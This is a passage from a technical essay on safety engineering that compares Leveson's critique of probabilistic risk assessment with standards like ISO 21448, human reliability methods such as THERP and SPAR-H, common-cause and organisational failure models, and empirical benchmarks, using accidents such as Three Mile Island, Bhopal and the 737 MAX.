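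In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that approving aircraft software on these grounds fell "far short of providing the assurance needed". Daniels and Tudor reply that the situation has improved because the industry now has decades of experience and better tools for mathematical proof, but they agree with Leveson that requirements are the main weakness.

Their examples are accidents in which software did what its requirements specified. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its thrust reversers and spoilers, the panels on the wings that help slow it, could deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered enough weight. Thomas (2018) reports that the reversers were delayed by nine seconds, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Airbus then cut the required load from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. In the two Boeing 737 MAX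 crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software correctly implemented requirements that led it to push the nose down after a sensor failed.

The same record is good evidence that rigorous development keeps coding errors from destroying airliners, but not that it protects them from unsafe requirements. Leveson can therefore use it to show that the remaining danger lies in the requirements.

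### Hazards without failures

Car makers have a separate standard for part of this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise because a function is inadequate even though nothing has broken. For example, an automatic emergency braking system whose radar, computer and brakes all work as designed might still mistake a metal sign above the road for a stopped car and brake hard in front of a lorry.

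Engineers using ISO 21448 look for such limitations and for the conditions that trigger them. They then improve the design, restrict where drivers can use the function, or help drivers respond. They test known hazardous situations and use varied driving and simulation to look for unknown ones. They aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

This answers Leveson's objection better than more rigorous coding could, because it makes developers question whether the specified behaviour is safe. The standard includes STPA among the methods they can use. MIT (2024) lists other documents that mention STPA, including a standard for connecting medical devices and draft guidance for digital controls in nuclear plants. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has worked with European and Brazilian regulators to evaluate STPA for aircraft certification.

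Under ISO 21448, developers set numerical acceptance criteria and validation targets to decide when they have searched enough. For example, a manufacturer might accept one needless emergency stop per 10 million kilometres. To support that figure with 95% confidence, its cars would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a needless stop. Unlike ISO 26262, this approach can measure the rate of a systematic problem, but it has the limits of all statistical testing.

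### Components that learn from data

Machine learning weakens the link between requirements and code that the older standards depend on. A developer can trace a conventional braking rule to the code that implements it, but a neural network that recognises pedestrians gets its behaviour from training examples. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The third edition of IEC 61508 largely leaves the subject to external guidance.

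ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the safety of machine learning components in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024 as a supplement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers start from the vehicle's safety requirements and derive requirements for the learned component, such as how far away and in what lighting it must detect people. They check the training and test data for missing groups, wrong labels and differences from real traffic. They also analyse how the component could produce a dangerous output, add safeguards around it, and monitor it once the vehicle is on the road. They use this work to build an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to evidence.

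ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a failure rate that every learned component must meet. Developers can use an error rate measured on test data as evidence, but they cannot treat it as the failure rate of a worn part. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 2% of test images and processes ten images before the car has to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten would be about one in 100 million billion. But the detector might miss a person in a dark coat on an unlit road in all ten images, so the developers need to know which pedestrians make up the 2%.

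## Human error probabilities and behaviour shaped by context

Most hazardous systems also depend on people, so a PRA usually includes a human reliability analysis (HRA). The analyst defines a task, such as starting emergency cooling within ten minutes of an alarm, and estimates the human error probability, which is the chance that a person or crew fails at it.

### From a task to a number

Most HRA methods draw on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published for the NRC in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into steps and asks how each could go wrong. The handbook gives a nominal probability for each kind of error, based on plant data and expert judgement. The analyst multiplies this probability by factors for conditions such as stress, then adjusts for the chance that somebody catches the error.

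Suppose an operator has to start the hypothetical tank's emergency cooling by hand. With invented figures, the operator misses the alarm once in 1,000 times and turns the wrong switch three times in 1,000, and extreme stress makes both errors five times as likely. The chance of an error is:

(0.001 + 0.003) × 5 = 0.02

Suppose a colleague checks the operator's work and normally misses one error in ten. If the operator's error probability is 0.02 and the two people's mistakes are independent, both will fail with probability 0.002. But they look at the same displays and may share a mistaken belief about the tank. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the colleague's failure probability once the operator has failed.

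| Dependence | Formula | Colleague fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0029 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.0046 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.011 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The analyst chooses the level, and that choice alone can change the answer tenfold.

Full THERP analyses take a lot of work. The NRC also uses a quicker method called SPAR-H, developed at Idaho National Laboratory. It has only two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight factors, including the available time, training, procedures and displays, and each rating has a multiplier for the nominal probability.

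Consider a diagnosis under extreme stress (a multiplier of 5), in a highly complex situation (5), with a poorly designed display (10). The combined multiplier, C, is 250, and 250 × 0.01 gives an impossible probability of 2.5. When at least three factors are worse than nominal, SPAR-H therefore requires a correction:

P(error) = 0.01C / (0.01 × (C − 1) + 1) = 2.5 / 3.49 ≈ 0.72

In effect, the correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 250 gives 250 to 99, a probability of about 72%.

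The correction keeps the probability below 1, but the three-factor rule can produce absurd results. A misleading display (50) in a moderately complex situation (2) gives a combined multiplier of 100 and an error probability of 1. If the operator is also under high stress (2), the correction applies because there are now three bad factors, and the probability falls to 0.67, even though stress is supposed to raise it.

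Boring and Blackman, of the Idaho laboratory, found that the method's manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers come from. Most of them trace back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is poor evidence that either is right.

### Operator error as a symptom

Leveson objects to treating a person's error like the failure of a part. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that people usually act reasonably on what the system shows them and what experience has taught them, so an error is often a symptom of bad design. She also doubts that analysts can always separate one error from the next. Someone steering a boat keeps correcting the course as the wind shifts and other vessels move, and a correction that fails is part of the same process as one that works.

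Leveson's view fits the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island well. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, while an indicator suggested that the valve was shut. Another instrument showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure, and the operators had been trained not to let it overfill. So they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. She writes that one of their major mistakes was following the procedures the utility had given them.

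Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency water in 1977 after a relief valve stuck open, but they found the leak before it damaged the core. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, which supports Leveson's claim that its causes lay in the instruments and training. But the earlier incident also made the later mistake predictable, because an analyst who had studied Davis-Besse could have assigned a high probability of error to a crew facing the same readings.

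Leveson also distrusts the common statistic that pilots cause 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents. The less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator, and reports rarely record the accidents that operators prevented. Hindsight makes the correct decision look more obvious than it was. Investigators can nearly always find a broken rule, because people routinely adapt written procedures to get their work done, even in nuclear plants.

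In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The official report listed four causes, all of them failings of the crew. It treated two features of the navigation computer as contributing factors rather than causes. The computer removed intermediate waypoints from the display when the crew selected a direct route, and it used names that differed from those on the printed charts. A jury later assigned 25% of the responsibility to the companies that supplied the computer and its data. Leveson considers such percentages arbitrary and useless for preventing the next accident.

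An analyst who takes error rates from accident reports inherits these judgements about blame. However, much of Leveson's criticism concerns how people explain accidents afterwards. An HRA analyst can predict that most crews will fail in a given control room without blaming any of them. SPAR-H, for example, multiplies the error probability by 50 when a display is misleading, which attributes the extra risk to the design. But the analyst must notice that the display is misleading before applying the multiplier, and Leveson's argument for fixing known flaws then applies.

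### The pilots in the 737 MAX assessment

MCAS was the automatic function that pushed the nose down in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's engineers had rated its unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed one failure per 100,000 flight hours. They assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised how Boeing had tested this assumption. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, that failure also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. According to a congressional inquiry, a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and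 judged the result catastrophic.

This is strong evidence for Leveson's claim that the design and the surrounding conditions shape what people do. It is weaker evidence against estimating human error, because Boeing's classification took the pilots' response largely for granted. If MCAS may misfire once per 100,000 hours and cause a crash no more than once per billion, the pilots must recover from all but one misfire in 10,000. SPAR-H's nominal probability for a diagnosis, with no adverse conditions at all, is 0.01. It would give:

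P(crash per hour) = 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Even a crude HRA would have given Boeing a reason to question the classification.

### Methods that put context first

Long before those crashes, HRA specialists had criticised THERP for neglecting context, and several later methods start from the situation instead of a list of steps.

In the NRC's ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), analysts search for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make a mistake likely. They start with the expected course of an accident and look for deviations that would mislead the crew, such as a failed gauge. Experts then estimate the probabilities.

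In Erik Hollnagel's CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), an analyst rates nine working conditions and uses the ratings to judge how much control people have over the situation. The simpler version of the method gives a range of error probabilities for each degree of control. The range is 0.1 to 1 for "scrambled" control, in which people act almost at random, and 0.001 to 0.1 for "tactical" control, in which they follow a known procedure.

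IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, is the NRC's newer family of methods. Its general-purpose version separates the chance that the crew runs out of time, *Pt*, from the chance that it fails for another reason, *Pc*, such as misunderstanding the plant or choosing the wrong response:

P(error) = 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc)

These methods answer Leveson's complaint that analysts treat people as components, at least when the analysts search for contexts seriously. They do not remove the judgement from the number. ATHEANA's calculation has roughly this form:

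P(error) = Σ P(context) × P(error in that context)

Suppose a crew always fails when an indicator is misleading and otherwise fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the indicator is misleading in 1% of accidents, the crew's overall failure probability is about 0.011, and nine-tenths of that comes from the misleading indicator. If the indicator is misleading in only 0.1% of accidents, the overall probability falls to about 0.002. The analyst has replaced a guess about a generic human error with a guess about how often the design will mislead people, which is the same problem as estimating the probability of an unknown wiring flaw. This is still an improvement, because searching for the contexts in which people err can reveal something to fix.

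### Predictions tested against crews

The largest test of these methods is the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014. Fourteen licensed crews responded to four accidents in the Halden research simulator in Norway. Two involved a ruptured tube in a steam generator, the vessel in which reactor heat turns water to steam, and two involved the loss of the steam generators' water supply. Each type of accident had a simple and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts, using methods that included THERP, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and CREAM, predicted how likely crews were to fail at defined tasks. The assessors summarised the predictions before they saw how the crews had performed.

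One pair of tasks closely resembled Leveson's valve example. The crew had used a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure, but the valve did not close fully, so the crew had to shut a second valve on the same line. Every crew did so in time when the indicator showed the relief valve as open, but none did when it wrongly showed the valve as closed.

The crews struggled with misleading instruments in the loss-of-water accident too. In the complicated version, two of the three gauges for the water level in the steam generators had failed. The procedure called for a last-resort method of cooling the reactor once two gauges read below 12%, which could never happen with those two gauges broken. Of the ten crews with usable results, seven did not start it before the steam generators ran dry. Of the three that did, only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong.

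Many teams underestimated the hardest tasks. In the complicated tube rupture, radiation indications that would normally help locate the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. One team had predicted a failure probability of 0.02. If that were right, and the crews' results were independent, the chance of seven or more failures would be less than one in 200 million. Another team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and made these predictions:

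| Task | Crews that failed | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the second valve despite the misleading indicator | all | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, complicated version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, simple version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| Start last-resort cooling after missing the first chance | 0 of 7 | 0.312 |

In the tube-rupture accidents, crews had to keep interpreting the plant as they worked through the emergency procedure, but this team had assumed that diagnosis was finished once a crew opened the correct procedure. The high figure in the last row comes largely from a pessimistic assumption about the time available. Many other teams also overestimated this task, mainly because they assumed that a crew that had failed once would probably fail again. All seven crews recovered as conditions changed and new information arrived. If the true probability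 of failure were 0.312, all seven would still succeed about 7% of the time, so the result suggests that the estimate was too high but does not prove it.

The predictions also differed between teams, by up to a factor of 100 in the tube-rupture accidents and roughly a factor of 10 in the others, even with the highest and lowest figures for each task excluded. No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator cannot rely on any of them to always err on the safe side.

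Taken together, the predictions were still mostly higher for the tasks that the crews found harder, although individual teams often ranked tasks in the wrong order. For the task with the broken gauges, which seven in ten crews failed, most teams predicted a failure probability above 0.1. Many of these predictions were too low, but they were still a clear warning.

The study provides much less information about routine tasks. For tasks that none of 14 crews failed, the NRC calculated that the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. Many PRAs use human error probabilities well within that range, and 14 successes provide little evidence for choosing between them.

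### Different teams, same method

The Halden study could not separate the method's effect from the analysts' because almost every team used a different method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had nine teams apply four methods, with at least two teams on each, and compared their predictions with the performance of four crews in an American plant's training simulator. This time the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

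The predictions varied less than in the Halden study and mostly followed the difficulty of the tasks. Some analysts had taken part in the earlier study, so experience may explain part of the improvement. But teams sometimes reached similar totals through very different reasoning. The two ASEP teams disagreed about how much of the risk came from diagnosing the problem and how much from carrying out the response. For the easiest task, one team using another method assigned probabilities to 14 separate steps, while a second assigned them to only two.

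The teams also disagreed about facts they could have measured. Crews took between 34 minutes and more than an hour to isolate a ruptured steam generator in an accident that had begun with a loss of water supply. One team had estimated 15 minutes and another more than 40. Errors like these matter because some methods are extremely sensitive to time. In another task, changing the estimated response time from seven minutes to nine raised the predicted probability of failure from 0.01 to 1.

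Teams still disagreed on such questions after visiting the plant. The two ASEP teams interviewed trainers about the hardest task and formed opposite impressions of whether the crews' training would help. In another case, two teams recognised that one problem could hide the signs of another. One team assumed the instruments were accurate, which added almost nothing to its estimate, while the other assumed they were inaccurate, which added 0.06.

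Forester and colleagues concluded that studying the situation in detail helps analysts understand why crews fail, especially in complex accidents. The ASEP team that went beyond its method's instructions identified the crews' difficulties better than the team that followed them closely. But a better account of the situation did not always produce a better probability estimate, because the methods gave analysts no reliable way to convert one into the other. That favours Leveson's practice of using the account to improve the design, although even the flawed probabilities contained some information about which tasks were hard.

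### Collecting more data

Researchers have since tried to replace some of this judgement with records of what crews do. The NRC developed a database called SACADA, in which instructors record operators' performance during simulator training, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects similar records under a programme called HuREX. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes using simulator data to help analysts better understand what influences crews and to compare digital with analogue systems. Bye also asks whether data could replace HRA methods altogether.

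Confirming with 95% confidence that crews fail at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The crews at Halden practised last-resort cooling after a loss of water supply only once every six years at their own plant. At that rate, 14 crews would need nearly 1,300 years to make 3,000 attempts.

Analysts can estimate an error probability sooner by combining records from many tasks, such as every time an operator read a gauge. They must then decide which occasions were similar enough to count together. Thousands of correct readings from a working gauge provide little evidence of how a crew would act if two of its three gauges had failed.

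## Whether dependent failures and organisational causes can be put into the calculation

Crews, instruments and safety devices at the same plant also share managers, and one round of cost-cutting can weaken all three. Leveson's main example is the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that gives off a lot of heat when it meets water, and about 40 tons of it escaped. By conservative estimates, 2,000 people died and 200,000 were injured.

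Leveson describes how the plant's several defences had deteriorated. The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at 5°C or below whenever it was in the system. Managers had turned the unit off to save money, let the chemical sit at nearly 20°C, and raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, and the flare tower, which should have burned it, were both out of service. Demand for the chemical had fallen since 1981, and under pressure from Union Carbide to reduce losses, managers had halved the operating and maintenance staff. A worker washed out some pipes without the safety disk that should have backed up the leaking valves. Inserting the disk was another department's job, and the person responsible had not come to work. Union Carbide's lawyers blamed sabotage for the water, but that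 would not explain why the defences were not working.

Leveson argues, as she does about the Titanic, that a PRA would most likely have treated these outages as independent. She does not cite an actual PRA of the plant, so this is a prediction about what analysts would have done. A better probability calculation would still have missed some of the problems, because the safety devices had design flaws that made them inadequate even in perfect working order. The escaping gas had nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could handle. The flare was far too small for the release, and the water sprays reached only about 50 feet, while the gas left a stack 108 feet high.

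Leveson took her name for the general mistake, the "Titanic coincidence", from Robert Machol, an American systems engineer. In *The Titanic Coincidence*, Machol (1975) told analysts to be "ruthlessly realistic" about unlikely events that seem independent at first glance. He was advising people who intended to go on calculating, and risk analysts have several ways to follow his advice.

### Shared causes among similar parts

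The simplest is the beta-factor model, which separates the failures that a part suffers alone from those it shares with similar parts. The shared fraction is β. If two valves each fail to open with probability Q, then:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each valve's failure probability Q is 0.01 and the valves share no causes of failure, both fail with probability 0.0001. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the probability is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, about 11 times as high. Adding a third valve would barely reduce the probability that all of them fail, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every valve in the group.

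The alpha-factor model drops that assumption. Analysts count how many failure events disabled one part, how many disabled two, and so on. A group of three valves might have 95 events that disabled one valve, three that disabled two, and two that disabled all three. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call it one of the most widely adopted models.

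In the American nuclear industry, these fractions come from plant records. According to the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search several sets of failure reports for events with a shared cause and enter them in a database. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimated the fractions from data up to 2020. Shared-cause events are so rare that an analyst's starting assumptions can strongly affect the result.

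The records cover the causes that similar parts often share, such as a design error, a faulty installation, a bad maintenance procedure or a damp room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a common-cause group as a set of usually similar components. It also warns that uncertainties in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures, so the error is not always in the direction Leveson expects. But Bhopal's refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare tower were different kinds of machine, and an analyst following the usual practice would not have grouped them. Managers had switched the refrigeration unit off, which is not a failure of the unit, so the outage would probably not have appeared in the failure reports.

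The standard fractions also contain no information about causes, and a β of 10% may be an average over well-run and badly run plants. The NRC does adjust the probability after the fact, when a deficiency in a plant's performance could have affected every redundant part in a group. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) assesses a method that includes the causes of failure in the estimate from the start.

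### When every failure rate rises together

A shared defect, such as a wrong maintenance procedure, can disable several pumps at once. Management decisions often have a different effect, as when a smaller maintenance budget makes every device fail more often but not all at once. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007), in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, points out that conventional common-cause models do not cover this general rise in failure rates.

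Invented numbers show how much it can matter. Suppose a plant has four safeguards, each out of service 10% of the time. If the outages are independent, all four coincide with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Now suppose the plant spends a tenth of its life under severe budget cuts. During the cuts each safeguard is out 70% of the time, and otherwise about 3.3% of the time, which still averages 10%. Then:

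P(all four out) = 0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.033⁴ ≈ 0.024

The answer is 240 times as high, even though each safeguard's own long-run record would look the same. Putting the budget into the calculation takes only one extra term, but it is hard to find out how much of the time the cuts are in force (here a tenth) and how far they raise the outages (here to 70%).

### From a ship's budget to a grounding

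Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy worked on a general method for adding such terms, called SAM (system, actions and management). In *The SAM Framework* (1996), they objected that classical PRA concentrates on the physical system and ignores the underlying causes of human error. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates SAM with a ship that loses propulsion and runs aground.

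The analyst begins with an ordinary PRA of the ship, covering the loss of propulsion, the drift, the grounding and the oil spill. The analyst then makes the probabilities in the PRA depend on people's actions and abilities, such as the quality of maintenance and the skill of the crew. Finally, the analyst makes those actions and abilities depend on management, through budgets, time limits and personnel policy.

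The National Academies gives no figures, but invented ones show how the links work. Suppose a tight budget raises the chance of poor maintenance from 10% to 40%, and the chance that the owner hires an unskilled crew from 10% to 50%. Suppose also that poor maintenance raises the chance of losing propulsion from 1 in 5,000 voyages to 1 in 1,000, and that an unskilled crew runs aground after 30% of propulsion losses and a skilled one after 10%.

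| | Adequate budget | Tight budget |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of propulsion, per voyage | 0.00028 | 0.00052 |
| Grounding after loss of propulsion | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Grounding, per voyage | 0.000034 | 0.000104 |

The tight budget triples the chance of a grounding because it makes the ship more likely to lose power and the crew less able to cope. An owner could weigh that increase against the money saved.

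The National Academies also rejects the common shortcut of splitting risk into fixed shares for human error and technical failure. A risk study of Prince William Sound in Alaska had assumed that human error causes 80% of the risk and technical failure the other 20%. But analysts can link nearly all failures to a human decision if they trace them back far enough, so the split depends on where they stop. Leveson makes much the same argument about choosing the starting point for an event tree.

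Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi reports that Murphy and Paté-Cornell's earlier work took its conditional probabilities from expert judgement. The SAM framework derives the link between management and workers' actions from four theories of behaviour, including that workers follow rules and that they choose rationally. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi objects that a workplace's climate and culture shape behaviour more than rational decisions and written policies do.

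The ship example did not test the method. *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) drew on three studies, one of them about Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that burned in 1988. Explaining a past accident can show that the framework can include the accident's causes, but not that it would have given the right probability beforehand.

### Airline mechanics and reactor training

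Ali Mosleh and a colleague proposed a more compact link in 1999, the omega factor. They defined ω as a part's rate of failure from organisational causes divided by its inherent failure rate:

total failure rate = inherent rate × (1 + ω)

If a pump inherently fails 10 times per million hours and ω is 0.5, the total rate is 15. If worse management raises ω to 2, the total is 30. For two redundant pumps under the same management, this change would double both failure rates and roughly quadruple the chance that both pumps are out of action.

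Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi, whose adviser was Mosleh, built a larger framework called SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis), which connects safety culture, management practices and individual performance to a PRA. In the worked example, an airline in financial trouble pays less attention to safety. It trains and hires less, its mechanics make more errors, and engines fail more often. The engine failure rate enters the fault trees and accident scenarios of an ordinary PRA. The model also includes feedback, because when errors rise, managers take safety seriously again. This answers one of Leveson's objections, that chains of events can hardly represent feedback.

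In a simulation of 15 years, the mechanics' error probability rose and fell, but the calculated accident risk changed by only about 0.5%. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi drew no conclusion from the size of the risk, because the example left out management's effects on flight crews, equipment and procedures. Some of the multipliers were also assumed values.

The example keeps PRA for the machinery and links it to networks of conditional probabilities. This approach is related to hybrid causal logic, which other researchers use to combine STPA with PRA. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi saw no need to model the whole system as a control structure, as STAMP does, because event chains already handle technical risks well, and thought a control model of the social side alone was more promising.

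Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues, in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, tried to base such a model of nuclear plant staff training on evidence. For each link in the model, they found supporting statements in at least three articles, standards or industry documents. They then rated the credibility of the source, the strength of the effect it described and their own confidence in the subject, on a scale where "likely" means a probability between 0.66 and 0.9. The resulting network gave a 2% chance of poor training when procedures and instructors were both good, 50% when both were poor, and 2.96% overall.

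They also searched for the model's keywords in about 15,000 problem reports that one plant had collected in a year. This gave 0.00023, nearly 130 times lower than their first estimate. To combine the two, they set the uncertainty for both by assuming a range of 0.005 to 0.1, although the plant's figure lies far below it. The combined estimate had a median of 0.0039.

The two figures probably do not measure the same thing. One is meant to be the chance that a training programme is poor, while the other depends on how many reports mention a training problem. Pence and colleagues acknowledge that underreporting would make a plant's training look better than it is.

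How much this matters depends on how many errors the accident requires. Suppose poor training raises an operator's error probability from 0.01 to 0.1. For a single operator, the overall error probability is 0.013 using the figure from the literature and 0.010 using the plant's figure, which is a small difference. If an accident requires separate errors by three operators who went through the same training programme, the probabilities are about 31 in a million and 1.2 in a million, which differ by a factor of about 25. The organisational term therefore matters most for accidents like Bhopal, where several defences have to fail together.

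Training experts at a nuclear plant checked the model's structure and content. Their approval supports its list of causes but not its probabilities, which Pence and colleagues offer "only for demonstration". The researchers had also not yet connected training quality to a human error probability in a PRA.

### A missing term and missing data

Leveson concluded in 2011 that there is "no effective way" to include management and organisational factors in a PRA, despite many well-intentioned efforts. In 2004 she had counted her own early attempts among the failures. She had added two levels of explanation to the chain of events, one for the conditions that allowed the events and one for underlying weaknesses, and applied the model to eight aerospace accidents. It worked better than a plain chain of events but gave her little help in choosing which organisational causes to include. Johnson tried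 to put management into fault trees in the 1970s and ended up with a checklist of hundreds of questions.

Those were mainly attempts to explain accidents, so their failure is little evidence about whether an organisational term can work in a calculation. A PRA that multiplies the probabilities of four outages as if they were independent has no such term, but the analyst can add one, as SAM, the omega factor and SoTeRiA all do. If Leveson means that the mathematics cannot include management, she is wrong.

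If she means that nobody has shown the resulting numbers to be right, the evidence supports her. SoTeRiA has many organisational terms but very little data for them, and more elaborate modelling will not fix that. Researchers who favour quantification say similar things. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi found that none of the existing quantitative frameworks adequately covered how to measure its factors, and wrote that without agreed principles "all models look equally good, or equally poor". Pence and Mohaghegh (2020), in *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, listed four key questions still open in a debate that began in the 1980s.

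Leveson's own group faced part of the same problem. In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, Marais (2005) developed a risk analysis that includes organisational factors but left the treatment of dependencies to future work.

A rough guess at the effect of an organisational cause can still be better than leaving it out of the calculation. In the example of the four safeguards, suppose the analyst knows only that severe budget cuts last for between 1% and 10% of the plant's life. The chance that all four safeguards are out together is then between 0.0024 and 0.024. That range is wide, but even its lower end is 24 times the figure obtained by assuming independence.

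Leveson would prefer a rule that the plant must not operate with its safeguards out of service. Bhopal had such a rule for the refrigeration unit, and managers broke it. An analyst using her approach would treat that as a failure of control and ask who should have enforced the rule, which can't be learned from an outage probability. But an analyst who wanted to know how often managers break such rules would again have to look for data.

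Pence and colleagues argue that the data already exist in the problem reports, maintenance logs and accident reviews that plants write for other purposes. But bad management also produces bad records. At Bhopal, staff seldom investigated leaks, and managers had stopped the logging of tank temperatures. Union Carbide's own auditors had found many of the faults two years earlier, but an analyst with only the plant's routine records could easily have mistaken the missing entries for a lack of problems.

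## How accurate and repeatable risk numbers have proved

Analysts can seldom check a calculated accident risk against experience, because the accidents are too rare, but they can check whether different teams get the same number for the same plant. The ASSURANCE project, which the European Union part-funded from 1998 to 2001, tested this, and Leveson cites it as evidence against PRA.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

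Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store. The store could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one large tank and 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. All the teams worked from the same documents and visited the site once. The organisers excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so the results can't show how well analysts handle the causes that most concern Leveson.

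Six of the teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the estimates ran from 2 in 100 million per year to 4 in 10,000, a 20,000-fold difference. The inputs show how this came about. The basic calculation was:

ruptures per year = rate per metre × length × share of the year in use

The team with the lowest estimate assumed 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours. Another team assumed 900 metres in constant use:

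0.0000001 × 100 × (20 / 8,760) ≈ 0.00000002

0.0000002 × 900 × 1 = 0.00018

These results differ by a factor of nearly 8,000, although the two failure rates differ only by a factor of two. The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about how long the pipe was and how often ammonia flowed through it. The team with the highest estimate assumed only 10 metres of pipe but expected external damage to cause most ruptures.

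Lauridsen and colleagues also found other causes of the spread. Teams took failure rates from different handbooks, or different rates from the same handbook. Some included valves and flanges (bolted joints), and some corrected for vibration and corrosion. Part of the spread came from the exercise itself, because the accident descriptions were ambiguous and the teams had little contact with the plant's staff, whereas an analyst working for the plant could have measured the pipe.

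The organisers therefore fixed some of the assumptions and asked for new estimates. For example, they told participants to assume that every pipe was 10 metres long and that three of the five carried ammonia for 8,000 hours a year.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After fixing the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
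| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The pipe estimates moved much closer together, but that does not show they were accurate. For another pipe, three teams gave exactly the same figure, 9 in 10 million per year. That is about what 10 metres of pipe gives at a generic rate of one rupture per 10 million metre-years, so if that rate is wrong, all three estimates are wrong.

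For the truck's unloading arm, one team divided the accident into four causes and had data on only one of them. Its guesses about the other three made up most of its total. Without that team, the spread would have been a factor of about 40. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because a different team raised its estimate from 7 in a billion to 5 in a million. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly factors of 10 to 100, except for the truck's arm, but in their own figures the ship's arm and the truck's tank also exceed that range.

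### Agreement on the order

The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. In the first round, four of the six thought a break at the ship's unloading arm was the most likely of the 11 accidents. After the organisers fixed the assumptions, all six did, although their estimates of its frequency ranged from 1.3 in 100,000 to 8 in 1,000 per year.

Lauridsen and colleagues also report that all the teams agreed in the first round that the truck's tank was the least likely to rupture, though one team's figures put the 10-inch pipe lower. In the second round, the team that had raised its estimate for the truck's tank moved it from last place to fourth. The rankings were more stable than the frequencies, but changing one input could still alter a ranking.

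The seventh team used no probabilities and instead counted how many independent barriers had to fail before each accident could happen. It ranked the accident involving the truck's tank among the most likely and the one involving the ship's arm among the least likely, the reverse of what most of the other teams had concluded. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, because counting barriers ignores how likely each one is to fail. STPA does not rank accidents this way, so the result is not evidence against it, but it is a reason not to assume that a method is more reliable just because it avoids probabilities.

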